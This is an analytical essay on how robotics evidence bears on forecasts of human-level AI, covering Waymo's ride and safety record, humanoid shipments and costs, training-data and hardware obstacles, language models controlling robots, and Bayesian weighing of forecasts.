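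Ride counts can mislead too. eWeek noted that rides had grown 25-fold in two years, doubling about every five months, and expected a million a week by early 2026 if this continued. But growth slowed, and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) tentatively puts September's rides at four million, or only about 920,000 a week. In California, where the regulator publishes the numbers, September rides were up 50% on a year earlier, a rate that doubles them about every 20 months (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

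### Waymo's scale and safety record

Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. It serves 13 metropolitan areas according to Herger and 15 according to Potter (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five of these areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

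Some rivals have dropped out, while others are growing. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox has opened a service in Las Vegas, eWeek reports. In China, Baidu said its Apollo Go service had passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Driverless cars can cover more miles without doing more useful driving. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. The cars were empty for 47.9% of the miles. Waymo may have been adding cars faster than customers, or preparing to operate in new areas.

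The cars also got help from Waymo's remote staff 161,824 times that quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. A service that depends on such help isn't "unaided" in the sense of the AI Impacts surveys.

Even with this help, the safety record is impressive. Waymo compared its cars' first 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, or about 185 instead of the roughly 1,026 expected with human drivers.

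Waymo made these calculations itself, but they have some outside support. Quartz (2026) reports that earlier versions of the research went through peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data. It also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets for comparison, so the record can't show how safe the cars are on freeways. It also can't yet show much about deaths, because human drivers in America would be expected to cause only about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles.

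### Where driverless cars still fail

On 11 November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Potter reports that the regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had offered freeway service in only five of its areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

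Waymo had already tried to fix the same fault with a recall in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Its freeway service stopped for more than two months and resumed at the end of July. In November the company announced another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said none of these incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

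Stopped school buses have been a similar problem. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to keep cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations now under investigation happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Remote help doesn't remove the risk. In January, an employee wrongly confirmed that no children were near a stopped bus, and the car drove on, HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports.

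These situations are all rare, so they hardly affect the average crash rate, but a human driver copes with most of them without special training. Transfer is therefore still incomplete even in the most successful use of embodied AI.

A fleet of driverless cars running the same software can also fail all at once, unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times. HeadTopics reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand.

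### How many humanoids makers ship, and what they cost

Humanoid robots are selling much faster than a year ago, but estimates of how many vary widely. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Smart Analytics Global of 19,100 worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which means the figure doubled about every six months. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a count of more than 22,000 from another firm, Counterpoint, and a Chinese alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from China alone. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000.

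Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. The manufacturer Unitree objects to including wheeled robots, which its competitor Agibot sells, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

Few of these robots seem to do factory or warehouse work. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown of their uses:

| Use | Share of shipments |
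|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Producing data and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Manufacturing and logistics together account for about 3,900 of the 22,000 robots in Counterpoint's figures, while Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70% of shipments. The two firms may be using different labels for similar sales, since Counterpoint's figures also add up to 70% if "commercial" includes hired performers and guides.

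The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% in two years, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of the drop may be because the company now sells smaller robots, such as the G1, which costs $13,500 and is only about four feet tall. The home robot Neo costs $20,000, or $499 a month, according to International Business Times Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000.

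The price of a robot can fall much faster than the cost of putting it to work. Ani Kelkar of the consultancy McKinsey estimates that the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on putting robots to work, and safety systems for most of the rest (Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*). On that estimate, a 72% cut in the price of the robot would lower the total cost by about 14%. Humanoids could save more if their lower weight made some of the safety equipment unnecessary.

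Hours worked and objects moved are better evidence of a robot's usefulness than shipments. International Business Times Australia reports that Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours during an 11-month trial at a BMW plant. They averaged 72 parts an hour but worked fewer hours than one full-time employee would have in that time. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. Neither total measures how often people had to step in.

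### Why use lags behind ability

Counting robots in use tends to understate what the best robots can do. A robot that can do a job may still need permission, safety equipment and a customer before it is put to work. Hubbard reports that California allowed Waymo to expand to 18 counties in August 2026, but that the company said it would do so gradually. Results from working robots may also come from older technology. By the time the totals from Figure's trial at BMW were ready, BMW was expanding its tests with newer models.

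However, only part of the delay between a demonstration and regular use has this effect. For most of the years between the 2005 desert race and the first public driverless rides, cars weren't reliable enough to drive alone. Their absence from the roads was a fair indication of their ability, though not of how fast they were improving.

Robots in use can also look more capable than they are. Shipment counts include humanoids hired to dance, remote workers may rescue driverless cars, and warehouses may rearrange their shelves to suit a robot arm. A forecaster should ask what is holding back each task. In February, package sorting was close enough to commercial use that cost and customers may have mattered as much as the robots' skill. But a lower price won't enable a robot to assemble furniture if it can't yet drive a screw.

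## Why physical skills have lagged and whether the lag will last

Roboticists disagree about why handling objects is so hard for robots. Some of the proposed causes could disappear within a few years, while others might take decades to remove. Each explanation also implies different successes and failures, so we can check it against what robots have managed so far.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. According to Rickard's summary in *Moravec's Paradox*, he explained that abstract reasoning evolved late in humans and rests on much older sensory and motor skills. Evolution had far longer to refine the older skills, so they are more complicated than they feel.

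Machines have not acquired skills in the order this explanation predicts, with the oldest last. Running is far older than tool use, but robots now outrun human sprinters and still struggle with hammers and plugs. Vision is older still, and computers learned to label photographs about a decade before they could write a good school essay.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that it can't predict which problems will be easy for AI. In this view, the paradox mainly reflects which problems AI researchers choose to work on. Researchers soon stop studying tasks that are easy for both people and computers, and few attempt tasks that seem hopeless for both. The tasks people discuss are therefore mostly ones where humans and machines differ.

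Moravec's argument also gives no date, so no particular success would show that the lag is ending. But it does identify a real difficulty. People can't describe how they balance or grip, which was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write out every rule. A machine can learn from examples instead, but it needs a great many of them, and robots have had few.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. For example, reading 12 trillion words at 230 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 99,000 years. He gave the 100,000-year figure for text alone in an interview for The Robot Report's *Why humanoid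 robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), so the estimate is only a rough order of magnitude.

Training a robot requires video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data. People usually collect this data by operating robots remotely, so eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. At current rates, he writes, robots would need 100,000 years to accumulate as much training data as ChatGPT had.

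That figure assumes a constant rate of collection. If the total doubled every year instead, one year of data would grow to 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. The start-up Generalist has since reported much larger datasets in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and, five months later, in *GEN-1*. The table converts its totals into years of continuous recording.

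| Dataset | Hours | Years | Doublings needed to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known to Goldberg, August 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 | 16.6 |
| Generalist's GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 11.7 |
| Generalist's GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | 10.8 |

Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company's data grew at a rate that would double it about every five and a half months. At that pace, it would reach 100,000 years of recorded activity in about five years. Two totals from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and the later doublings would require enormous amounts of new data. Recording 100,000 years of activity would take about 440,000 people working full-time for a year. At $10 an hour, their wages would total nearly $9 billion, which is expensive but affordable for the largest technology companies.

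Generalist says that data no longer limits robotics. The company has an obvious interest in this claim, but it also reports that GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each of several tasks. We would expect this result if scarce data had been holding robots back. Generalist concedes that GEN-1 can't do every task and, according to The Robot Report, warns that some tasks require a success rate above 99% to be useful.

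The number of hours also doesn't measure how varied the data are. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. Those data are excellent for teaching robots to sort parcels but of little help in teaching them to make a bed. However, robots may need far less than 100,000 years of data. That figure is based on how much data current methods used for language, and children learn to handle objects within a few years.

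Goldberg expects working robots to close the gap. A company would first combine machine learning with established engineering, such as explicit geometry and physics, to make a robot good enough to sell. The robot would then collect data at work, which the company would use to improve it and extend it to related tasks. Waymo's cars and Ambi's sorting machines already do this. Other roboticists have more confidence in learning. In a debate Goldberg moderated, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data-driven methods, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

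If data is becoming less of an obstacle, each new generation of models should need less practice to learn the same unfamiliar tasks. More hours of recordings alone wouldn't show this, because they might repeat what earlier recordings contained.

### Scaling laws for robots

A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. Scaling laws let developers of language models predict how much better a larger model would perform. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) pooled results from 198 papers to quantify how robots' performance depends on computing, model size and the amount of training data.

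Generalist also reports scaling laws from its own data. For tasks such as handling clothes, it found that a model's error in predicting the next movement fell predictably as the number of training examples grew. The company uses this curve to estimate how much more data a customer's task would need. But the curve measures only prediction error, and a small error that is harmless in the middle of a reach may ruin a grasp.

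Even a reliable scaling law can imply slow progress. Suppose that ten times as much data halves a robot's failure rate. To go from 95% success to 99.9%, the robot must fail one fiftieth as often. That takes 5.6 halvings, or about 440,000 times as much data. If the dataset doubles every six months, growing it that much will take more than nine years. If ten times as much data instead cut failures to a tenth, the robot would need only 50 times as much data, which would take less than three years.

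The existence of scaling laws is encouraging, but a forecaster also needs to know how quickly task completion improves with scale. A published curve of failure rates on real chores would be much stronger evidence than a curve of prediction errors, provided that later, larger models also fit it.

### Slow trials and unreliable simulations

A software developer can run thousands of tests at once, but every trial on a real robot takes time. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At two minutes each, these take one robot 100 hours, and any change to its control program may require a new test. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested language models extensively in simulation but could include only a few trials on a real four-legged robot, because these had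 to happen one after another.

If slow trials are a major obstacle, robots should learn faster where simulation can replace physical trials. This has happened with movement. Goldberg notes that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single control program on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs. The program then controlled real robots without further training.

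Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. The result of a grasp depends on exactly where the gripper touches the object, how both surfaces deform, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. A robot trained in a simulator may learn a grip that works only in simulation. Soft objects are harder still, and Newman adds that they can shift so suddenly that the robot has to react at once.

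This explains why robots learned to run before they learned to plug in a cable, which Moravec's argument does not. If robots trained only in simulation began to handle cloth and food as well in real kitchens as in virtual ones, that would be a sign that the obstacle was disappearing. The shortage of data would shrink at the same time, because an accurate simulator can produce as much practice as the available computing power allows.

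### Hands, touch and the limits of video

Videos of people at work are a possible source of training data besides simulation, but they are hard to use because recovering precise three-dimensional movements from a flat image is very difficult. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking, but he doesn't expect a solution to this problem in the foreseeable future.

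Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, criticises plans by Figure and Tesla to train humanoids on videos of human workers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that even perfect tracking of people's hands would not be enough, because videos show how fingers move but not what they feel.

Brooks starts his argument from machine learning's success with speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, people already had ways to record, store and transmit the signal without losing what a listener, viewer or reader needs. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out how much of a voice they could discard while keeping speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so Brooks thinks companies are training their models on the wrong data and that more of it won't help.

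To show how much touch matters, he cites two videos from the laboratory of the researcher Roland Johansson. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She drops matches, struggles to turn one round and takes four times as long, although she can still feel with the rest of her hand. Each fingertip normally has about 1,000 pressure receptors.

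Robot hands are a separate problem. The most common gripper still has two parallel jaws, a design that dates from the 1960s. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Newman reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single fingertip, but that none of these sensors withstands heavy use. He thinks controlling a good hand may be as hard as building one.

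Brooks lists five advances that useful robot hands require: cheaper mechanisms, better artificial skin, long-lasting sensors, programs that adjust a grip as it slips, and learning methods that prepare the hand before contact. He thinks they have to arrive together, because research groups have little reason to adopt one without the others. If so, progress could remain slow for a long time and then speed up once the last missing advance arrives. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who preferred humanoids, so he too has a commercial interest.

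Later results have partly contradicted Brooks. He illustrated human dexterity with two of Holson's tasks, hanging up a dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robot had cleaned peanut butter off its gripper without touch sensors, though nobody has yet demonstrated a robot hanging up the shirt. Cameras can evidently replace touch for more tasks than he expected.

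But that company's robots took four to ten times as long as a person on most tasks, and the woman with numb fingertips took four times as long as usual. One person with one match is weak evidence, but both cases suggest that a lack of touch may make many tasks slow rather than impossible. The lack of touch would then mainly affect whether a robot can do the work more cheaply than a person, as the definition of high-level machine intelligence requires.

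It would show that this obstacle is weakening if robots matched human speed at fiddly tasks without a sense of touch, or if a robot hand with sensitive fingertips lasted through a year of factory shifts.

### Acting in real time

A robot that is falling over can't wait the minute that a language model may spend thinking before it answers. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints requires about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested, without extended reasoning, produced one every two and a half to five seconds. They would have to become 200 to 400 times faster, or about eight doublings in speed.

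The researchers then removed this handicap by pausing the simulator while each model decided what to do. The models still failed at most tasks that required them to move the joints themselves, so slowness can't have been the main cause of these failures. None of them got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. On kitchen tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a plate on the stove, their success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%.

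Engineers already work around the delay by having a small, fast program keep the robot balanced or move its arm while a slower model decides where to go and what to pick up. The need for quick reactions is therefore probably the easiest of these obstacles to avoid, at least when a robot can pause between steps. It would stop being an obstacle for general models if they performed as well without the pauses as with them.

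### Whether general models can carry robotics with them

Language models have improved much faster than robots. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026) argues that robots can use little of that progress now but could use much more later. Robot foundation models contain vision-language models, but usually small ones. Physical Intelligence's π0 used one with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Figure's Helix uses one with seven billion. Once such a model can identify the objects on a table and understand an instruction, a more capable one won't necessarily improve how the robot moves its arm.

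Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* links recent progress in robotics to progress in models that handle several kinds of data. The two views are compatible if robotics benefits from the methods and cheap models that language research produces, but not directly from each new flagship model.

The Foundation's essay describes several ways the link between software and robotics progress could strengthen. A general model might control a robot directly or, more plausibly at first, direct a smaller program that handles the movements. It might also build much better simulators, work out the missing information in existing videos, or invent a more efficient training method. Any of these could bypass the slow collection of robot data. Robots might then improve suddenly, which a forecast based on today's scaling laws would not predict.

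The author has two main reservations. Robots may need real-world data that no amount of intelligence can replace. Coding agents haven't yet transformed robotics, which is some evidence for this. Ordinary robot models might also become good enough first, making help from general models unnecessary.

Anthropic tested part of this idea with a robot dog in August 2025 (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, and only one team could use Claude. The teams had to connect to the robot's camera and laser sensor, write a program to steer it, track its path, detect a beach ball, and make the robot fetch the ball by itself. Claude Opus 4.1, the company's best model at the time, couldn't do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

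Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model worked through the tasks three times.

| | Time for the four tasks both human teams finished | Time for all five tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
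| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Claude was therefore about twenty times as fast as the better human team. It was at least ten times as fast on every task that either team had finished, and it wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Claude went from failure to this result in less than a year, which is rapid progress, especially since Anthropic hadn't tried to improve its models' robotics skills.

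But the times measured how long it took to write working software for the robot, not how fast or skilfully the robot moved. Claude was compared with one small team of beginners, and an experienced roboticist would have been quicker. The comparison left out operating the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller, which Claude couldn't do, and fetching the ball with the controls Claude had written. None of the tasks involved designing the low-level control that keeps the robot dog on its feet.

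Claude also failed at the one task that required careful contact with an object. It got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. The human teams' programs had failed too, although people steering by hand could do it after some practice. A more experienced Anthropic researcher later programmed the robot to bring the ball back autonomously, and Ilie and colleagues think Claude could probably manage with more time and better tools. The experiment strongly supports the view that general models speed up robot programming, but it is weak evidence about manipulation.

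Berman and colleagues' study, published three weeks later, helps fill this gap. The researchers gave language models a robot arm and a vision-language-action model, a robot foundation model that turns images and instructions into movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposed movement. The language models succeeded far more often this way than when they controlled the arm directly, but every combination did worse than the robot model alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the best language model in most of the study, interfered too often.

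On three new tasks that the robot model never completed by itself, however, several language models had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. General models may therefore help robots where they need it most, in transferring skills to unfamiliar tasks. Simple aids also helped. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor that reported the object and distance at any point in the camera image, its success rate at controlling the arm directly rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. Much of its trouble evidently came from locating objects imprecisely.

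In the real world, none of the models could steer the robot dog through one lap of an office corridor. One detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot straight at the door until the researchers stopped it.

Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, thinks the usual objections to using language models to control robots are beginning to weaken with the newer models Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. He compares such a model to a puppeteer because it can operate any connected robot from a data centre, so one update could improve many kinds of robot at once. He acknowledges that these systems still perform far worse than specialised ones, and that slow responses and poor reliability remain problems.

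If advances in general models begin to drive advances in robotics, a new model should improve robots' results on handling tasks without any new robot data. Astra's brief lead in the RoboDojo simulation may be an early example, although its difficulty with precise movements suggests that the lead came from reasoning rather than physical skill. Repeated gains on real robots, particularly in tasks that depend on contact, would be much more convincing.

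### How fast factories could build the robots

A new program can reach millions of computers in a day, but somebody has to build each robot. This limits how soon robots could do much of the world's physical work, though it doesn't delay human-level AI under the AI Impacts definitions, which disregard adoption.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated current output and growth for Epoch AI.

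| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the trend in humanoid robots continued, there would be about 75 million of them by 2031. The researchers distrust this projection because output started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. The trend has held so far, since even the lowest estimate of shipments in the first half of 2026 exceeds the researchers' figure for all of 2025.

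They then asked what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant could be quicker. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

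Most parts wouldn't be a problem. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor turn a heavy joint slowly and with force. The humanoid in the researchers' calculation needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of these a year. Current production would be enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, so progress on hands might make this shortage worse.

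Denain and Rivière conclude that output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, and at a constant ten million a year, factories would need a century to build one billion robots. But output would probably keep growing, and it could grow considerably faster if robots help to build other robots, which the study leaves out.

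Robot prices should fall as production grows. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes it falls by 20% with each doubling of production, as happened with solar energy. After ten doublings, a humanoid would cost about $11,000. Estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40% per doubling, so the cost after ten doublings could be anywhere from $60,000 to $600.

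Robots can become much cheaper. Chinese makers sell four-legged models for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, with basic ones at about $1,600. Lower prices help research, because a laboratory that can afford a hundred robots can run a hundred trials at once and record a hundred times as much data as it could with one.

Production would be less of a limit if reducer output grew faster than planned or if makers found designs that need fewer reducers. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could raise it 10 to 30 times.

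## Combining the evidence in a forecast

The weight robots deserve in a forecast depends on how it defines human-level AI. If the definition includes physical work, human-level AI arrives only when machines match people at both mental and physical work. If it covers mental work alone, robots matter only indirectly. A robot that learns a chore from one demonstration suggests that machines can learn other things from few examples too. Slow progress in robotics could also hold back AI research, which needs chips and data centres that people still have to build.

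### The later of two dates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines have a 60% chance of matching people at mental work by 2040 and, if they do, a 40% chance of also matching them at physical work by then. The chance of both is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Two forecasters who accept these numbers could still put the chance of "human level" AI by 2040 at 60% and 24%, because the first counts only mental work and the second counts physical work too.

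The 40% depends on how closely progress in the two kinds of work is linked. In the next table, the overall chances stay at 60% for mental work and 30% for physical work, and only the strength of that link changes.

| Link between the two | Chance of physical parity if mental parity arrives | Chance of physical parity if it doesn't | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Moderate | 40% | 15% | 24% |
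| As strong as possible | 50% | 0% | 30% |

The last row describes a world in which only general models can solve robotics. A forecaster who estimates the two chances separately and multiplies them is assuming they are independent, and gets 18%.

Treating related steps as independent causes a larger error as the number of steps grows. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have an 11% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, but an 80% chance if they succeed or fail together. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the chances of many steps, one of which is a new way of training AI by trial and error, given a 40% chance. A critic replied that machines able to learn as people do could also learn physical skills, since a person can learn most of these from scratch within ten years. If the critic is right, success at the training step should greatly raise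 the chances of the physical steps after it.

If mental and physical parity each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the two are independent, the chance of both arriving by then is only 25%. The median date for reaching both is therefore later than 2040, so a forecaster can't just take the later of the two separate median dates.

### How far an impression should move a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability:

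new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if progress is fast ÷ chance of the evidence if progress is slow).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, to a "fast" world, where human-level AI, including physical work, arrives within 15 years. A researcher then says that progress is exponential. Perhaps 90% of researchers would say so in a fast world, but 70% might say so in a slow one, because they would still have better coding tools and see more papers every year. Multiplying the odds by 90/70 gives 27 to 49, so the probability rises only to about 36%.

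Today's robot failures should also change the forecast only a little. They are almost certain if AI progress is slow but still likely if it is fast, because robots could fail at most chores until a few years before they succeed. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance in a fast world | Chance in a slow world | A 30% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher reports exponential progress | 90% | 70% | 36% |
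| Robots fail at most household tasks | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| Both of these | | | 32% |
| Robots' failure rate on a fixed set of chores halves every six months for three years | 50% | 10% | 68% |

The two impressions nearly cancel out. The record in the last row would change the forecast far more, because it would be five times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, but nobody has yet compiled such a record for household robots.

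### Why a thousand researchers are not a thousand witnesses

If ten researchers report exponential progress, a forecaster can apply Bayes' rule once for each report only if the researchers reached their impressions independently. Ten independent reports would raise the probability from 30% to 84%. If all ten report rapid progress because they use the same coding assistant, their reports count as one, and the probability rises only to 36%. If they work in three quite different settings, their reports might count as three independent ones, which would raise it to 48%.

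Opinion in the AI industry tends to move all at once. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after Claude Opus 4.5 was released, he said they were transforming his profession. Wiblin estimates that tens of thousands of other programmers were saying much the same. The Epoch Capabilities Index had started rising faster a year earlier, when reasoning models arrived, and showed no comparable acceleration during those two months.

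The programmers may have been right. In Wiblin's account, agents had become reliable enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. Steady improvement can cross such a threshold suddenly. But the programmers' change of mood was evidence about the level agents had reached, not about a change in pace. Their reports were also largely a single piece of evidence, however many people made them.

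Different forecasts can also rely on the same source. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes several prominent people who moved their dates earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic. He asks why they needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Treating METR's report and each revised forecast as separate evidence counts the same observation several times.

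### What prominent forecasts require of robots

The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's broader milestone, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither milestone includes physical work.

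The group's model uses data on software and money but none on robots. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus one keeps doubling. If AI now makes programmers twice as fast, this quantity is 1, and three doublings bring it to 8, which means programmers work nine times as fast. If the true speed-up today is only 1.5, the quantity starts at 0.5 and needs one more doubling to reach 8. An error of this kind shifts the forecast only slightly if the doubling time is right, but METR's developer trials showed how badly people can misjudge the speed-up.

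The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel questioned in April and May. To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial AI system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened.

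The headline date assumes that the event happens before 2100, so it is earlier than the date the full forecast implies. If the chance of it happening before 2100 is 80%, an even conditional chance by 2050 amounts to a 40% overall chance by then. The panel's 75% conditional chance by 2065 amounts to 60%. The overall chance would therefore reach 50% around 2057, though this estimate is rough because it combines separate medians. The experts also disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across the panel's earlier questions, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

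The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when general AI will arrive, and only one involves a robot. For "weakly general AI", *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

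To count as "general AI", a system must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many fields and solve programming problems at the level of a job interview. It must also assemble a detailed model Ferrari racing car from written instructions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the full criteria, states that one successful demonstration of the assembly is enough. A credible statement by the developers that their system meets all the criteria would also settle the question.

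Building the car would still be a considerable achievement, since Rivière and Denain class furniture assembly by robots as "early research", the least advanced of their five stages. But the criteria set no limit on cost or time, and the robot has to succeed only once. Meeting them would fall far short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every physical task at lower cost than a human worker.

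| Milestone and date of forecast | Physical work required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | None | 2027 |
| Weakly general AI, October 2026 | None | September 2027 |
| General AI, October 2026 | Assemble one model car | November 2030 |
| The panel's AGI, spring 2026 | None | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Why the narrower definition has the later date

The panel's definition of AGI leaves out robots, yet its forecast date is about twenty years later than the one for general AI that includes a robot. The panel's date is also later than the dates AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI, which includes all physical work (2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey). If robots were the main reason the forecasts disagree, the panel's date would be the earliest.

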